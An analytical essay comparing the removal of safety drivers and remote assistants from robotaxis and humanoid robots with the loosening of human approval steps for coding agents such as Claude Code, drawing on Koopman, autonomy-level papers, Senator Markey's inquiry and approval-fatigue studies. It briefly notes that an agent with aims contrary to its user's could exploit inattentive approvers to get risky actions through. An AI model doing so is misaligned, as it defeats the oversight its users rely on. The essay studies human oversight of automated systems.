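# Removing human backup from robots as a precedent for human approval of AI agents' actions

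## The people who back up robots and the people who approve agents' actions

Companies that run robotaxis (taxis with nobody at the wheel) or build humanoid robots employ human backup, meaning people whose job is to step in, decide or help when an automated system cannot proceed safely alone. The companies tend to describe this job as shrinking over time. In Motional's *Smart Choices*, a robotaxi developer's account of its remote staff, a product manager describes human help as needed "coming out of the gate". According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), the company's driving software needs less help as it improves, though a person remains available.

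Software agents are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by acting on computers, accounts or services. Some of them wait for a person's permission before taking an action, and their makers now offer ways to make them stop less often. In 2024, Waymo's robotaxis were already driving tens of thousands of miles a day with only riders inside. Whether this is a precedent for agents depends on what the human backup did before Waymo removed them.

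### Two requests for help

A Waymo car on a narrow, blocked street has to make room for a truck. It has few places to go because its software normally keeps it off private driveways. The car sends a request to a remote worker, who sees the live camera feeds and a 3D picture of what the car has detected, and can rewind the video. The worker proposes a path. The software evaluates the proposal but keeps control of the car, and may still keep it stopped if it rates that as safer. If the car cannot get going again, Waymo sends people to retrieve it.

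A programmer is using Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, in Manual mode. Before running the project's tests, Claude Code stops and shows the command, `npm test`. The programmer can answer yes or no, or choose one of two other answers that approve the command and also reduce the number of later questions. One tells Claude Code not to ask again about commands that start this way, and the other switches to "auto mode", in which an automated classifier reviews actions in the programmer's place.

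The remote worker gives advice, which Waymo's software can reject, whereas the programmer gives or withholds permission, and the program around the AI model enforces that decision regardless of what the model would have done.

### The vocabulary

A safety driver sits inside an automated vehicle, watches it and takes over when needed. In remote assistance, a distant person answers a vehicle's or robot's request for advice while the machine keeps control. In teleoperation, a distant person directly controls the machine's movements. Robotaxi companies carefully distinguish advice from control, as the title of Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) suggests. A vehicle that cannot continue should reach a minimal risk condition, the safest stable state available to it, such as a stop at the roadside.

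An approval step makes a software agent wait for a person to permit an action. Auto-approve is a setting that lets the agent act without a person permitting each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes the default as "purposefully conservative", with Claude Code asking for approval before every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). It presents auto mode as a way to start a large task and walk away.

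A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Exposure is the number of miles, hours or actions over which somebody counts failures. Waymo's cars drive over four million miles a week, so ten failures in a week would come to about one per 400,000 miles. To calculate a software agent's failure rate, somebody has to count its actions as well as its failures.

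### Six jobs around a robot

Phil Koopman has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for about 30 years. His *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* lists six roles that people play around embodied AI, meaning AI that runs a physical machine. A person can fill each role on site or remotely. Public argument about robotaxis has mostly been about whether the remote worker is a "driver" or an "assistant", which Koopman thinks is the wrong question.

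An operator runs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering. The driver of an ordinary car is an operator, and so is a teleoperator who drives from an office using a replica steering wheel. A supervisor watches the automation and has to notice trouble without being prompted and then intervene. The supervisor's controls may be a full set of pedals or a single red button.

A decider answers specific questions from the system, such as whether a traffic light is red, whether it is safe to drive over an object, or whether the car may go ahead with a lane change. The decider doesn't have to watch anything between questions. Under Koopman's test, a person is supervising if they must notice the problem themselves, and deciding if the automation must notice it and send them a request.

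A responder takes over in situations with no ready list of answers, such as a stuck vehicle, a crash or a passenger in difficulty. After a Waymo car struck a student on foot in Santa Monica, a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the curb, according to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Waymo has a separate team for this kind of work.

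People on standby wait to take on another role, often as a pool in something like a call centre, and must stay alert enough to answer in time. Maintainers fuel, clean, repair and diagnose. One person may hold several of these roles in a shift, but Koopman wants the responsibilities kept separate.

The decider's responsibility is the one in dispute. Robotaxi companies hold that remote assistants have no responsibility for safety, and an industry consortium's guidance states that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions. Koopman argues that software able to act with enough confidence would not need to contact an assistant, and that contacting one would be a waste of time if the reply made no difference. On this argument, the reply affects what the vehicle does, so the assistant ought to take due care over it.

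NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, but there was no crash. Investigators have yet to determine the probable cause, and the order of events does not prove that the reply set the car moving. Still, the car had stopped correctly before anyone advised it, which suggests that the adviser plays a part in safety.

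### Where the approval step fits

Koopman's description of the decider closely fits a programmer using Claude Code. The system initiates a request, which may be for permission to proceed with a planned action, so an approval step puts a person in the decider's role. This is an inference, since his essay is about physical machines and does not deal with software agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of ways to evaluate agents, reproduces a scale from the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, that makes a similar distinction for software. Under "human-in-the-loop", the system proceeds only if a person approves, so in robotaxi terms the person is a decider. Under "human-on-the-loop", it acts on its own unless a person steps in to stop it, so the person is a supervisor.

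A safety driver is a supervisor, there to step in when the software is wrong and doesn't ask for help because it hasn't detected the problem. A company that removes its safety drivers has to rely on the software to detect its own errors, but it can keep its deciders. Waymo did, and in February 2026 it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars. A programmer who switches a coding agent to auto-approve removes the decider. The equivalent for a robotaxi company would be to shut its remote assistance centre, and Koopman expects robotaxis to need remote deciders for the foreseeable future. Removing safety drivers is therefore not a precedent for removing human approval of an agent's actions.

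The comparison between the two groups is imperfect because different things trigger the requests they receive. A Waymo car typically sends a request because its software cannot settle something, whereas Claude Code sends one because a rule requires it, regardless of the model's confidence in its plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, the program checks each proposed action against rules that deny, rules that ask and rules that allow, in that order. Most commands that only read files run without a prompt.

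A programmer who reads every prompt can therefore also catch commands that the model proposed confidently and wrongly, as a supervisor would. Removing the approval step could then do more harm than removing a remote assistant who hears only about the software's doubts. How much more depends on whether people read the prompts, and a person who has approved `npm test` forty times probably no longer does. Waymo's cars also asked for help by rule as well as when in doubt. They called for guidance at any dead traffic light, and Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) reports that these calls swamped the remote staff when a power cut hit a whole section of San Francisco.

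### Five jobs around a software agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), from the University of Washington, gives the fullest account of people's role in the work of software agents. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and it names each level after the job left to the user. It counts whoever makes the initial request as the user, even if that is another AI system.

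They illustrate each level with the same model, tools and request. The agent can browse the web, run code and write documents, and the request is to explain the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since ChatGPT.

- Level 1, operator. The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked, and carries out none of its own suggestions until the user approves.
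- Level 2, collaborator. User and agent divide the work and do it in parallel. The user can edit the plan directly and take over any part of it.
- Level 3, consultant. The agent plans and leads. The user comments, answers questions about direction and can pause the work, but may have no way to take it over.
- Level 4, approver. The agent comes back only for things that block it, such as a login or a missing access key, and for sign-off on consequential actions.
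- Level 5, observer. The agent does everything. The user can read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

Under these levels, an agent that must consult its user before each action has low autonomy, however capable it is, so a coding agent that asks before every command sits well below level 4. If it asks only before consequential actions, it moves up to level 4, where a person still decides whether those actions go ahead. Only the step to level 5 removes that person from the decision. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), a scheme for companies that build their own agents, assigns risk tiers to the same levels: low for 1 and 2, medium for 3 and 4, and high for 5.

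Feng and colleagues also list what can go wrong at level 4. Users may lose interest and approve actions without scrutiny. An agent with aims contrary to its user's could exploit that to get approval for something risky. The agent also has to recognise which actions are consequential, much as a robotaxi has to recognise when it has misread a scene.

They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A developer can build a highly capable agent to check in constantly, or let a mediocre one run unattended on a narrow task. An agent that can only use a calculator has little power to act, but it may run all day unsupervised. If they are right, the view that systems outgrow human backup is incomplete, because a better system may need less help, but someone still has to decide whether to give it less.

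The test they propose for measuring autonomy does not fit this claim well. An evaluator runs the agent on a set of tasks with no user involvement, then adds approvals, then consultation, and so on down the levels until the agent's success rate passes a threshold. The level at which it passes is its level of autonomy. This procedure measures how much help the agent needs, and a more capable agent will need less. The test and the claim are compatible if capability sets the minimum human involvement needed to get the work done and the designer decides how much to require above that. This weakens the claim, but it still shows that capability alone does not settle whether to remove the person. They also propose that an outside body certify the highest level at which a given agent may run.

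The scheme fits robotaxis poorly because it is based on the user's role. A robotaxi's user is the passenger, who takes no part in the driving, so the scale would put the car at or near level 5. It leaves out the people who respond when the car needs help, because they work for the company. With coding agents, by contrast, the customer approves the actions.

### What the driving levels leave out

Liu and colleagues trace numbered scales of automation to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank drew up for undersea teleoperation. The best-known descendant is the scale from SAE International, the automotive engineering body. At Level 0, a human does all the driving. Level 1 adds a single assistance function, and Level 2 combines several while the driver stays engaged. At Level 3, the car drives itself under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take control. At Level 4, it needs no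 driver within specified conditions, and at Level 5, it needs none anywhere.

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) adapts this scale to AI agents, with levels from A.0 to A.5. It replaces the driver with a "principal", the person or group on whose behalf the agent acts. At A.2 the principal must stay engaged and be ready to take control at any time. At A.3 the agent does most tasks alone but relies on the principal's input for critical decisions. At A.4 the agent handles everything in certain circumstances, and the principal oversees it in the rest. At A.5 the agent acts without oversight or control.

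The levels of the two scales correspond more closely than the human roles do. SAE's Level 3 driver takes over the driving, whereas the principal at A.3 supplies an answer, so the adaptation replaces a reserve driver with something like a decision-maker. The top level also changes meaning. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel do not consider A.5 a desirable goal unless strict limits apply to what the system can do and affect, because it means losing control of the system. They also rate agents separately on how much the agents can change their surroundings, since the autonomy level alone does not show how much damage an agent could do.

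Koopman objects to using the SAE levels to infer how people are involved. The levels divide only driving, and the fallback when driving fails, between the automation and a human driver, and leave out everyone else. Companies advertise a feature as Level 4 and still have people drive the car manually in some tests, respond remotely to its requests for guidance, rescue it when it gets stuck and wait on call in case it does. Waymo classes the Austin car's system as Level 4, a label that gives no hint that a worker in Michigan would make a decision about a school bus. Koopman's more combative *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* suggests that such a car arguably drops to Level 2 for a few tens of seconds whenever it requests help. Few in the industry would accept that, but it shows how little the standard labels establish about the remote worker's role.

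### Matching the roles

The table pairs each of Koopman's roles with the closest job involving a software agent. The pairings are inferred from the definitions above, and neither Koopman nor Feng and colleagues propose them. His division between on-site and remote work mostly disappears for software, because a person can usually press the same button from anywhere. None of the six robot roles matches the collaborator, because nobody splits the driving with a robotaxi.

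| Robot role | Example in a robotaxi service | Nearest software counterpart | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | Driver or teleoperator | User who does the work with the agent's help (level 1) | Close |
| Supervisor | Safety driver | User who watches the agent work and interrupts it; the level 5 observer is a weaker version, with logs and an off-switch | Partial |
| Decider | Remote assistant who answers a specific question | Person at an approval step | Close, but a rule usually triggers the question and the answer binds |
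| Responder | Remote or roadside crew after a crash or a stuck car | User who sorts out a failure the agent cannot resolve | Partial: usually the customer, with no special training |
| Standby | Pool of remote staff waiting for requests | None in ordinary use; the test proposed by Feng and colleagues provides a standby user | None |
| Maintainer | Depot and repair staff | Administrator who keeps the agent's permission settings in order | Loose |

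## How robot companies remove the human backup

Robotaxi companies usually remove the human driver in stages. They first move the person away from the controls, to another seat or a following car, and then to a desk. The desk worker watches a car at first, and later only responds to its requests for help. The company then spreads fewer workers over more cars. This order is a reconstruction from what several companies do. A company can skip a step, or have cars at two steps in the same city, as Tesla did in early 2026.

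### A driver at the wheel

London is at the first step. On 3 September 2026, Uber and Wayve, a British developer of driving software, began offering rides there in electric Fords with a licensed driver behind the wheel. Transport for London, the city's transport authority, approved up to 15 cars for a one-year trial, according to Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*. The driver's hands stay off the wheel unless the car needs an intervention (The Business Times, *Uber and Wayve win licences for supervised robotaxis in London*). The driver can still do everything an ordinary driver can, including braking before the software has registered a problem.

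Journalists saw the drivers step in almost at once. During a demonstration on 1 September, one briefly took the controls at a junction near Big Ben. A Wayve executive called this "exactly why we start with safety operators", according to The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service*. Eastern Eye describes another ride, in which the rear doors of a parked van appeared to swing open as the car pulled away in a narrow side road. The car braked sharply, an alarm sounded and the safety driver took over for a few seconds. Wayve said afterwards that the driver had chosen to take over and that its software would have coped. That may be true, but it went untested because the driver intervened.

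The law requires a driver in Wayve's cars, so the driver's presence is weak evidence of how good the software is. Popa (2026) explains in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* that the cars hold private hire licences, which require a human to be present, and that a separate permit route for driverless services remains unused. Neither Uber nor Wayve would give a date for removing the driver. Waymo told AFP that it intended to carry passengers in London without a driver by the end of 2026, if the government approved. The Department for Transport was working towards a framework for 2027.

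Safety drivers can become less useful before the company removes them. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves people to monitor the system and handle unusual cases, but takes away the routine work that kept them in practice. A commentary from Bangor University applies her argument to London, where Wayve's safety drivers do less as its software improves. The commentary also cites a colonoscopy study in which clinicians' detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they had used AI routinely. Driving is a different skill, so the figures do not carry over, but they are some evidence that working with automation can weaken people's skills.

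### A monitor in another seat, or another car

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a monitor in the front passenger seat. It tested cars without one in December and began selling rides in them in January 2026, according to Geo News' *Elon Musk's Tesla robotaxi expanded to Austin without human safety drivers*. At first, Tesla removed the monitors from only a few of its Austin cars. In the San Francisco Bay Area, it put its monitors in the driver's seat. In *Tesla launches public Robotaxi rides in Austin with no Safety Monitor*, Klender describes that service as essentially the same as an Uber driver using Tesla's driving software.

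A monitor in the passenger seat sees and hears what a driver would and can still notice trouble without being alerted. The monitor is still responsible for supervising the car, but has no pedals and can reach the steering wheel only from the side, which makes it much harder to intervene.

When Tesla removed the safety monitors from its robotaxis' front seats, observers noticed another car following the robotaxi. According to BGR's *Tesla's Robotaxis No Longer Have Safety Drivers In This US City*, some people claimed that the monitors had moved into these chase cars, though nobody had officially confirmed what the cars were for. A monitor in a chase car could see how the robotaxi behaved in traffic and reach it quickly if it got stuck, but could not grab the wheel and would need a radio link to stop it. Musk announced rides with "no safety monitor in the car", which would be true whether or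 not a monitor was following in another car.

By August, Tesla's whole Austin fleet appeared to be running unsupervised, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*. Tesla's driverless cars had covered nearly two million miles by the end of September, according to Motorhead (2026) in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, a newsletter critical of the company. Motorhead adds that Tesla cannot sell driverless rides in California, although Waymo and Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, can.

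### A distant person with some of the controls

Much of the public information about remote staff comes from an investigation by Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts. In February 2026 he wrote to Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. All seven companies replied by letter, including Aurora, which runs driverless trucks (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*).

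Tesla was the only company to report that its remote staff may drive its cars. According to its letter, they watch a queue of help requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them. They can advise the car, change its path, nudge it a short way forwards or backwards, unlock its doors, reboot it or give it a new destination. If everything else fails, they may control it directly. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, though according to another passage it must be at a standstill. The car's software then caps the speed at 10 mph.

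Under these limits, Tesla's remote workers can use a driver's controls to move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it, but they can't do most of a driver's job. For example, they can't swerve around a pedestrian at 30 mph, because the car would not let them take control at that speed. The work still carries risk at low speed. Motorhead counts five crashes in federal reports that happened while a Tesla teleoperator was driving. In four of them, the car had stopped or could not proceed before the person took over, which fits Tesla's description of remote driving as a last resort.

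Waymo has a narrower tool of this kind, which can prompt a stopped car to creep at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, from a lane on a fast road onto the shoulder. Only specially trained US staff may use it, and Waymo wrote in a February letter that nobody had ever used it outside training. Aurora, May Mobility and Motional wrote that their staff have no access to steering or brakes.

A company could also have remote staff watch the cars continuously and intervene when they see something wrong. None of the seven companies clearly claims to do this. Zoox comes closest. It writes in its letter that staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car sends a request. It does not explain whether monitoring includes looking for driving errors, which would make these workers supervisors in Koopman's sense.

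There are good reasons to doubt that a remote supervisor could replace a safety driver. Koopman (2025), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, points out that a remote person cannot feel the car shake, may not hear where a sound comes from and may have poor video at night. The industry often says a person can take over in ten seconds. Koopman thinks that is enough time on an empty highway, but that someone called into a dangerous scene might need 45 seconds or a minute. By then the danger has usually passed or done its damage, so the person can reliably help only after the car has reached a stable state on its own. Markey's office also cites research suggesting that a connection delay of 300 milliseconds can be enough to make remote driving dangerous.

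### A distant person who only answers

Waymo's remote staff work from a shared pool and answer requests from the cars, usually within seconds, rather than watching them continuously. The car keeps driving and working on the problem while it waits, and Waymo reports that in the "vast majority" of cases the car solves it before the worker answers. The median one-way connection delay is about 150 milliseconds from the US centres and 250 from those in the Philippines, where about half the staff work. A person takes far longer than that to look at the scene and respond, so connection delay matters much less here than it would for remote driving.

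Without a safety driver, nobody is in a position to notice when a car makes a mistake with high confidence. Koopman thinks many robotaxi incidents happen because the car fails to detect that it should ask for help. He mentions cars from two companies that drove into freshly poured concrete. He also mentions a car from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, that began moving again after a collision without waiting for remote help and dragged a woman underneath it.

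The person who remains can still cause harm. Koopman recounts that a remote assistant in San Francisco told a Waymo car that a red light was green. The car entered the intersection and had a mishap with a vehicle crossing on green, without serious injury. All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. This is plausible when the car has its own evidence against the advice, such as when it detects a cyclist in the path a worker has proposed. It is much less plausible when the car requests help with the colour of a light, because its software may have been unable to identify the colour.

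Waymo also says in its letter that a car may send a request as an extra safeguard even when it could confidently proceed. This partly answers Koopman's argument that confident software would have no reason to send one. But a human reply is a safeguard only if it can make the car more cautious and not less, and the wrong reply about the school bus in Austin gave a stationary car a reason to go.

Two of the smaller companies use remote staff much like an approval step. May Mobility's cars have a set of pre-approved driving behaviours, and its staff suggest or approve choices outside that set. A Motional car stops, describes the situation and proposes a plan, which a remote worker can approve or replace. In both cases the software checks the road again before the car moves and can still reject the approved action, whereas a coding agent normally treats approval as final.

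### Fewer people for each car

In February 2026, Waymo had 3,000 cars and one remote worker on duty for every 43 of them. The fleet had grown to between 4,000 and 4,500 cars in 15 US metropolitan areas by October, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California in September. Waymo reportedly wants 20,000 cars by the end of 2027 (*Waymo Plans to Quintuple Fleet To 20,000, According to Reports*, Claims Journal, 2026).

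Waymo told Markey that requests per mile have fallen "materially" and that it expects them to keep falling, and staffing to fall as a result. It did not say how fast requests per mile were falling. Even if the decline were steep, Waymo might not need fewer workers. If requests per mile halved while miles grew fivefold, it would have to handle two and a half times as many requests.

At this step, the service loses spare staff capacity, though individual workers keep all their powers. That capacity matters when many cars request help at once, as they did in the San Francisco power cut. Zoox tracks how busy its remote staff are and will take robotaxis out of service if those staff are overstretched, so the number of staff on duty can still limit the number of cars on the road.

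A falling request rate is also hard to interpret. The cars may be driving better, or the company may have set them to request help less readily. Koopman warns that pressure to reduce requests works against safety for this reason. Motional gave Markey more informative figures on what the requests are about. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions concerned unusual stationary obstacles. After improvements to the software's lane changes and other avoidance manoeuvres, that share is about 6%. This is decent evidence that the software now handles one kind of problem that used to need remote help. It doesn't show whether total requests fell, since the share could also shrink if other requests increased. Markey's office also notes that Motional's cars typically run with a person on board.

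### What the companies would not tell Senator Markey

In his letter, Senator Edward J. Markey asked 14 questions about remote operations. One was how often remote sessions occur, per mile or per trip, and what proportion lead to human input that changes the car's driving plan. All seven companies refused to give the frequency, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

The companies refused in different ways. Aurora said the frequency "varies". May Mobility argued that companies measure it differently, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo called the data a trade secret and said the raw number of requests was "not material" to judging its system. Tesla's letter skips question 1(c) and ends by citing trade secrets for whatever it left out.

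May Mobility has a point about raw counts. Waymo's total would include all the requests that its cars resolved by themselves, and one company might count mostly cleanliness checks while another counts mostly lane closures. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which a person changed what the car was going to do, which is much closer to the dependence he wanted to measure. With a common definition, companies could report the number of these sessions per thousand miles. Until they do, outsiders will know roughly how many remote workers Waymo has but almost nothing about how much its cars rely on them.

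The companies answered more fully about connection delay. Average one-way delays ranged from 100 milliseconds to at least 300, although Aurora and Tesla gave no figures. Markey's office concludes, fairly, that each company is setting its own safety threshold, since no federal standard exists and no research has established what delay would make remote assistance dangerous. The office is less convincing when it suggests that a few hundred milliseconds could decide whether somebody lives, because the companies do not use remote assistance to avoid collisions. A more realistic danger is that a worker approves a path that was clear when the car sent the picture but no longer is.

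The office also argues that a car which pulls over when it loses contact must depend on its remote staff. The car does depend on them to finish some journeys, but if it can pull over safely without them, it does not depend on them to avoid a crash. The two kinds of dependence call for different rules. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* reports that Markey has asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car safety regulator, to investigate, and is working on legislation.

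### Temporary or lasting

The companies' statements about the future of human backup seem to conflict. Motional turns its workers' decisions into training data "intended to reduce the need for assistance over time", but Tesla promised Markey that "we will continue to build robust remote assistance operations" as it grows. Waymo says in its letter that staffing will follow the falling request rate, but also that it "will maintain a mix of local and international" remote staff as it expands around the world.

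Most of the conflict between the companies' statements disappears when safety operators in the car are considered separately from remote staff. Wayve's remark that it "starts" with safety operators refers to the person at the wheel, whom every robotaxi company hopes to remove. Motional and Waymo expect each car to need less remote help, but they could still keep a remote centre for as long as the cars run. None of the seven letters gives a date for closing a remote centre or describes a service without remote staff.

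Tesla's promise deserves some caution because the company was writing to a senator worried about safety and overseas labour, and the same paragraph praises the American jobs that remote assistance creates. Koopman has no such reason to stress that these jobs are permanent, yet he reaches a similar conclusion. He expects that companies will not fully remove the human this decade, and probably not in the next, because rare situations will keep leaving cars stranded. He thinks they are competing to reduce human attention enough to make money, without a catastrophe along the way.

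### Humanoids start with the remote worker

Nobody can sit inside a humanoid robot, so makers often begin with teleoperation instead, and the operator's movements also serve as training data. When 1X, a Californian company, opened orders for its home robot NEO in October 2025, it offered buyers sessions in which its staff would remotely guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. 1X presented these sessions as a way of teaching the robot. When Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried NEO before the launch, a remote operator controlled everything she saw it do.

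Tesla staff likewise helped run the Optimus humanoids that mingled with guests at a company event in October 2024. Figure, another Californian maker, has published films of household tasks that it describes as fully autonomous. Such films show that the robot completed a task at least once, in a take the company chose, but they don't include a failure rate.

A robotaxi's software does the driving from the first day, and the safety driver checks it. The company can therefore remove the driver without the car gaining any new ability, once it is more confident in what the car can already do. In a teleoperated home robot, a person does the work, so the software has to take over that work before the person can be removed. A fall in the share of teleoperated chores would therefore be evidence of new ability.

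### Moved out of sight, or removed?

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. He told Patel in the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that the sight of an empty driver's seat is a little deceptive. He said companies have not really removed the person: "we've moved them to somewhere where you can't see them." He added that he did not know the specifics of Waymo's system.

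The main task of Waymo's safety drivers was to catch the software's mistakes. Waymo stopped having a person do this in real time, rather than moving the task to its remote centres in Michigan and the Philippines. The people in those centres do a different job, which a car with a competent driver would hardly need. There were also too few of them to replace the drivers one for one, since keeping a safety driver in every car would take up to 3,000 people on duty and the company had about 70 remote workers.

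Karpathy is right that people still influence what the cars do and that passengers cannot see them. The companies refuse to publish how often this happens, so regulators cannot see it either. His remark fits Tesla better, since its remote staff can drive the cars, and it would fit the first driverless rides in Austin almost literally if the monitors were in the chase cars. It fits a teleoperated humanoid best, because a person in another building is doing the housework.

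## How approval steps are removed from software agents

A robotaxi company decides when to remove its safety drivers, and the drivers have no say. The person who approves a coding agent's actions, by contrast, can also turn off the approval step. In Claude Code, a programmer does this by pressing Shift+Tab a few times. An employer can turn off the step for its whole workforce, and Anthropic can do so for everyone who has never changed the settings, as it did in August 2026.

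### From a question per command to none

A programmer in Manual mode can reduce the number of prompts by adding an allow rule, a standing permission for a named command. A rule for `npm test` gives up little control. A rule that covers every command starting with `python` lets the agent do nearly anything without approval, because it can write a Python program to do it.

"Accept edits" mode lets the agent create, change, move and delete files inside the project folder without asking. It suits programmers who prefer to review all the changes together afterwards. Bypass mode, which a programmer can start with the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, runs nearly every action immediately, without approval from a person or an automated check. Rules that forbid an action still apply. A few actions, such as the most destructive deletions, still bring up a prompt, though the programmer can turn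 off the deletion prompt too.

The table adds auto mode and follows the current documentation from Anthropic. Nobody has to go through the settings in this order.

| Setting | What runs without a person's permission | Who typically chooses it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Manual | Mostly reading | Anthropic, as the default until August 2026; now a user or employer |
| Allow rule | The named command, or every command that fits a pattern | User or employer |
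| Accept edits | File changes inside the project folder | User |
| Bypass | Almost everything | User |
| Auto | Whatever the automated check lets through | Anthropic, as the default since August 2026 |

Many programmers had removed most approval prompts before Anthropic changed the default. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June. The company reports that 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules for Python and similar tools that had much the same effect. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode.

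Anthropic has sometimes tightened approval requirements. In June, Anthropic (2026) added an approval prompt to "accept edits" mode for changes to files that can run code, such as those a computer runs whenever someone opens a terminal. The software also ignores attempts to turn on auto or bypass mode from a project's own settings file, so downloading someone else's project does not let its author turn on either mode.

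### What people do with practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) compares newer and more experienced users of Claude Code, based on interactive sessions by people who had signed up since 19 September 2025. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve, giving no permissions by hand, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Auto mode had not yet been publicly released, so for most of these users, nothing replaced the human approver when they used full auto-approve.

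Experienced users in the study also interrupted Claude Code more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude Code starts work until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people oversee the agent. Someone who approves every command rarely needs to interrupt, because they can refuse a command before it runs. Once they stop approving commands, they can only watch and step in. In Koopman's terms, they have gone from decider to supervisor. That is the safety driver's job, which robotaxi companies are trying to eliminate.

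The explanation is plausible, but other things could produce the same figures. Anybody who signed up after 19 September and reached 750 sessions by the time of the study averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have differed from other users from the start, in which case the rise partly reflects who kept using the tool rather than the effect of experience. Both figures are also averages over all users with a given amount of experience, so they do not show that the same people auto-approve and interrupt. Anthropic adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and that Manual mode was the default, so some newcomers may have been approving commands only because they had not yet found the auto-approve setting.

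Even if the explanation is right, the figures don't measure whether the supervision works. That would require counting the harmful actions the agent attempted and how many of them a person stopped in time. A person who interrupts 9% of turns may have caught every serious mistake or none. The reasons for interrupting don't help much either. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% came from users who already had enough help to carry on alone. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but the categories don't separate stopping a dangerous command from clearing up a misunderstanding about a file format.

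A supervisor may also notice a mistake too late to prevent it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, found that each user prompt sets off around ten actions on average and sometimes more than a hundred. A supervisor who notices a mistake in the fourth action during the seventh can help only if somebody can undo it. The longest stretches of unattended work have also grown. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the turn length that only one in a thousand turns exceeded rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, before falling back somewhat. Watching an agent's output for 45 minutes is the kind of monitoring that Bainbridge thought people do badly.

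Among Anthropic's own staff, by contrast, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session from August to December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic treats this fall as a sign that people need to step in less, and the rise among experienced customers as a sign that those customers are watching actively. Both may be true, but if so, a rise or fall in the intervention rate is weak evidence about safety on its own. The staff figures are better evidence because they include a success rate, although Claude did the grading and the rate measures finished tasks, not harm avoided.

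All of this evidence comes from one company's customers, and the Claude Code figures overwhelmingly concern programming. Software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test it, compare versions and review it before release. In law or medicine, checking an agent's answer may take as much expertise as producing it, and Anthropic expects people in those fields may remove approval steps more slowly.

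### Approval fatigue

While Manual was still the default, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. It attributed this to "approval fatigue", in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August, the company was reporting 97%.

A high acceptance rate alone is poor evidence of fatigue, because a person who read every command carefully would still accept them all if they were harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but still thinks a rate this high suggests that many people approve commands without thinking.

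The company tested this by hiring 1,053 testers for what they thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts.

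That decline is good evidence that fatigue exists. But about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early, before 50 other prompts could have worn them down. They may not have known enough to recognise the danger, or may not have cared much what happened in a test environment that held none of their own work. A programmer with a live customer database would have more reason to read the prompt. The company that commissioned the study was also about to make the automated check its default. The study shows that a prompt can be almost worthless as a safeguard, but it probably doesn't show that prompts are this ineffective for people who have something to lose.

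Claude Code can also draw up a plan and ask for approval before it starts. Users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people read the plans, though the 39% doesn't measure how many dangers they catch, since a programmer may reject a plan simply because they want a different feature. The difference in rejection rates fits Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, in which people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only about 20% of the decisions about how to do it.

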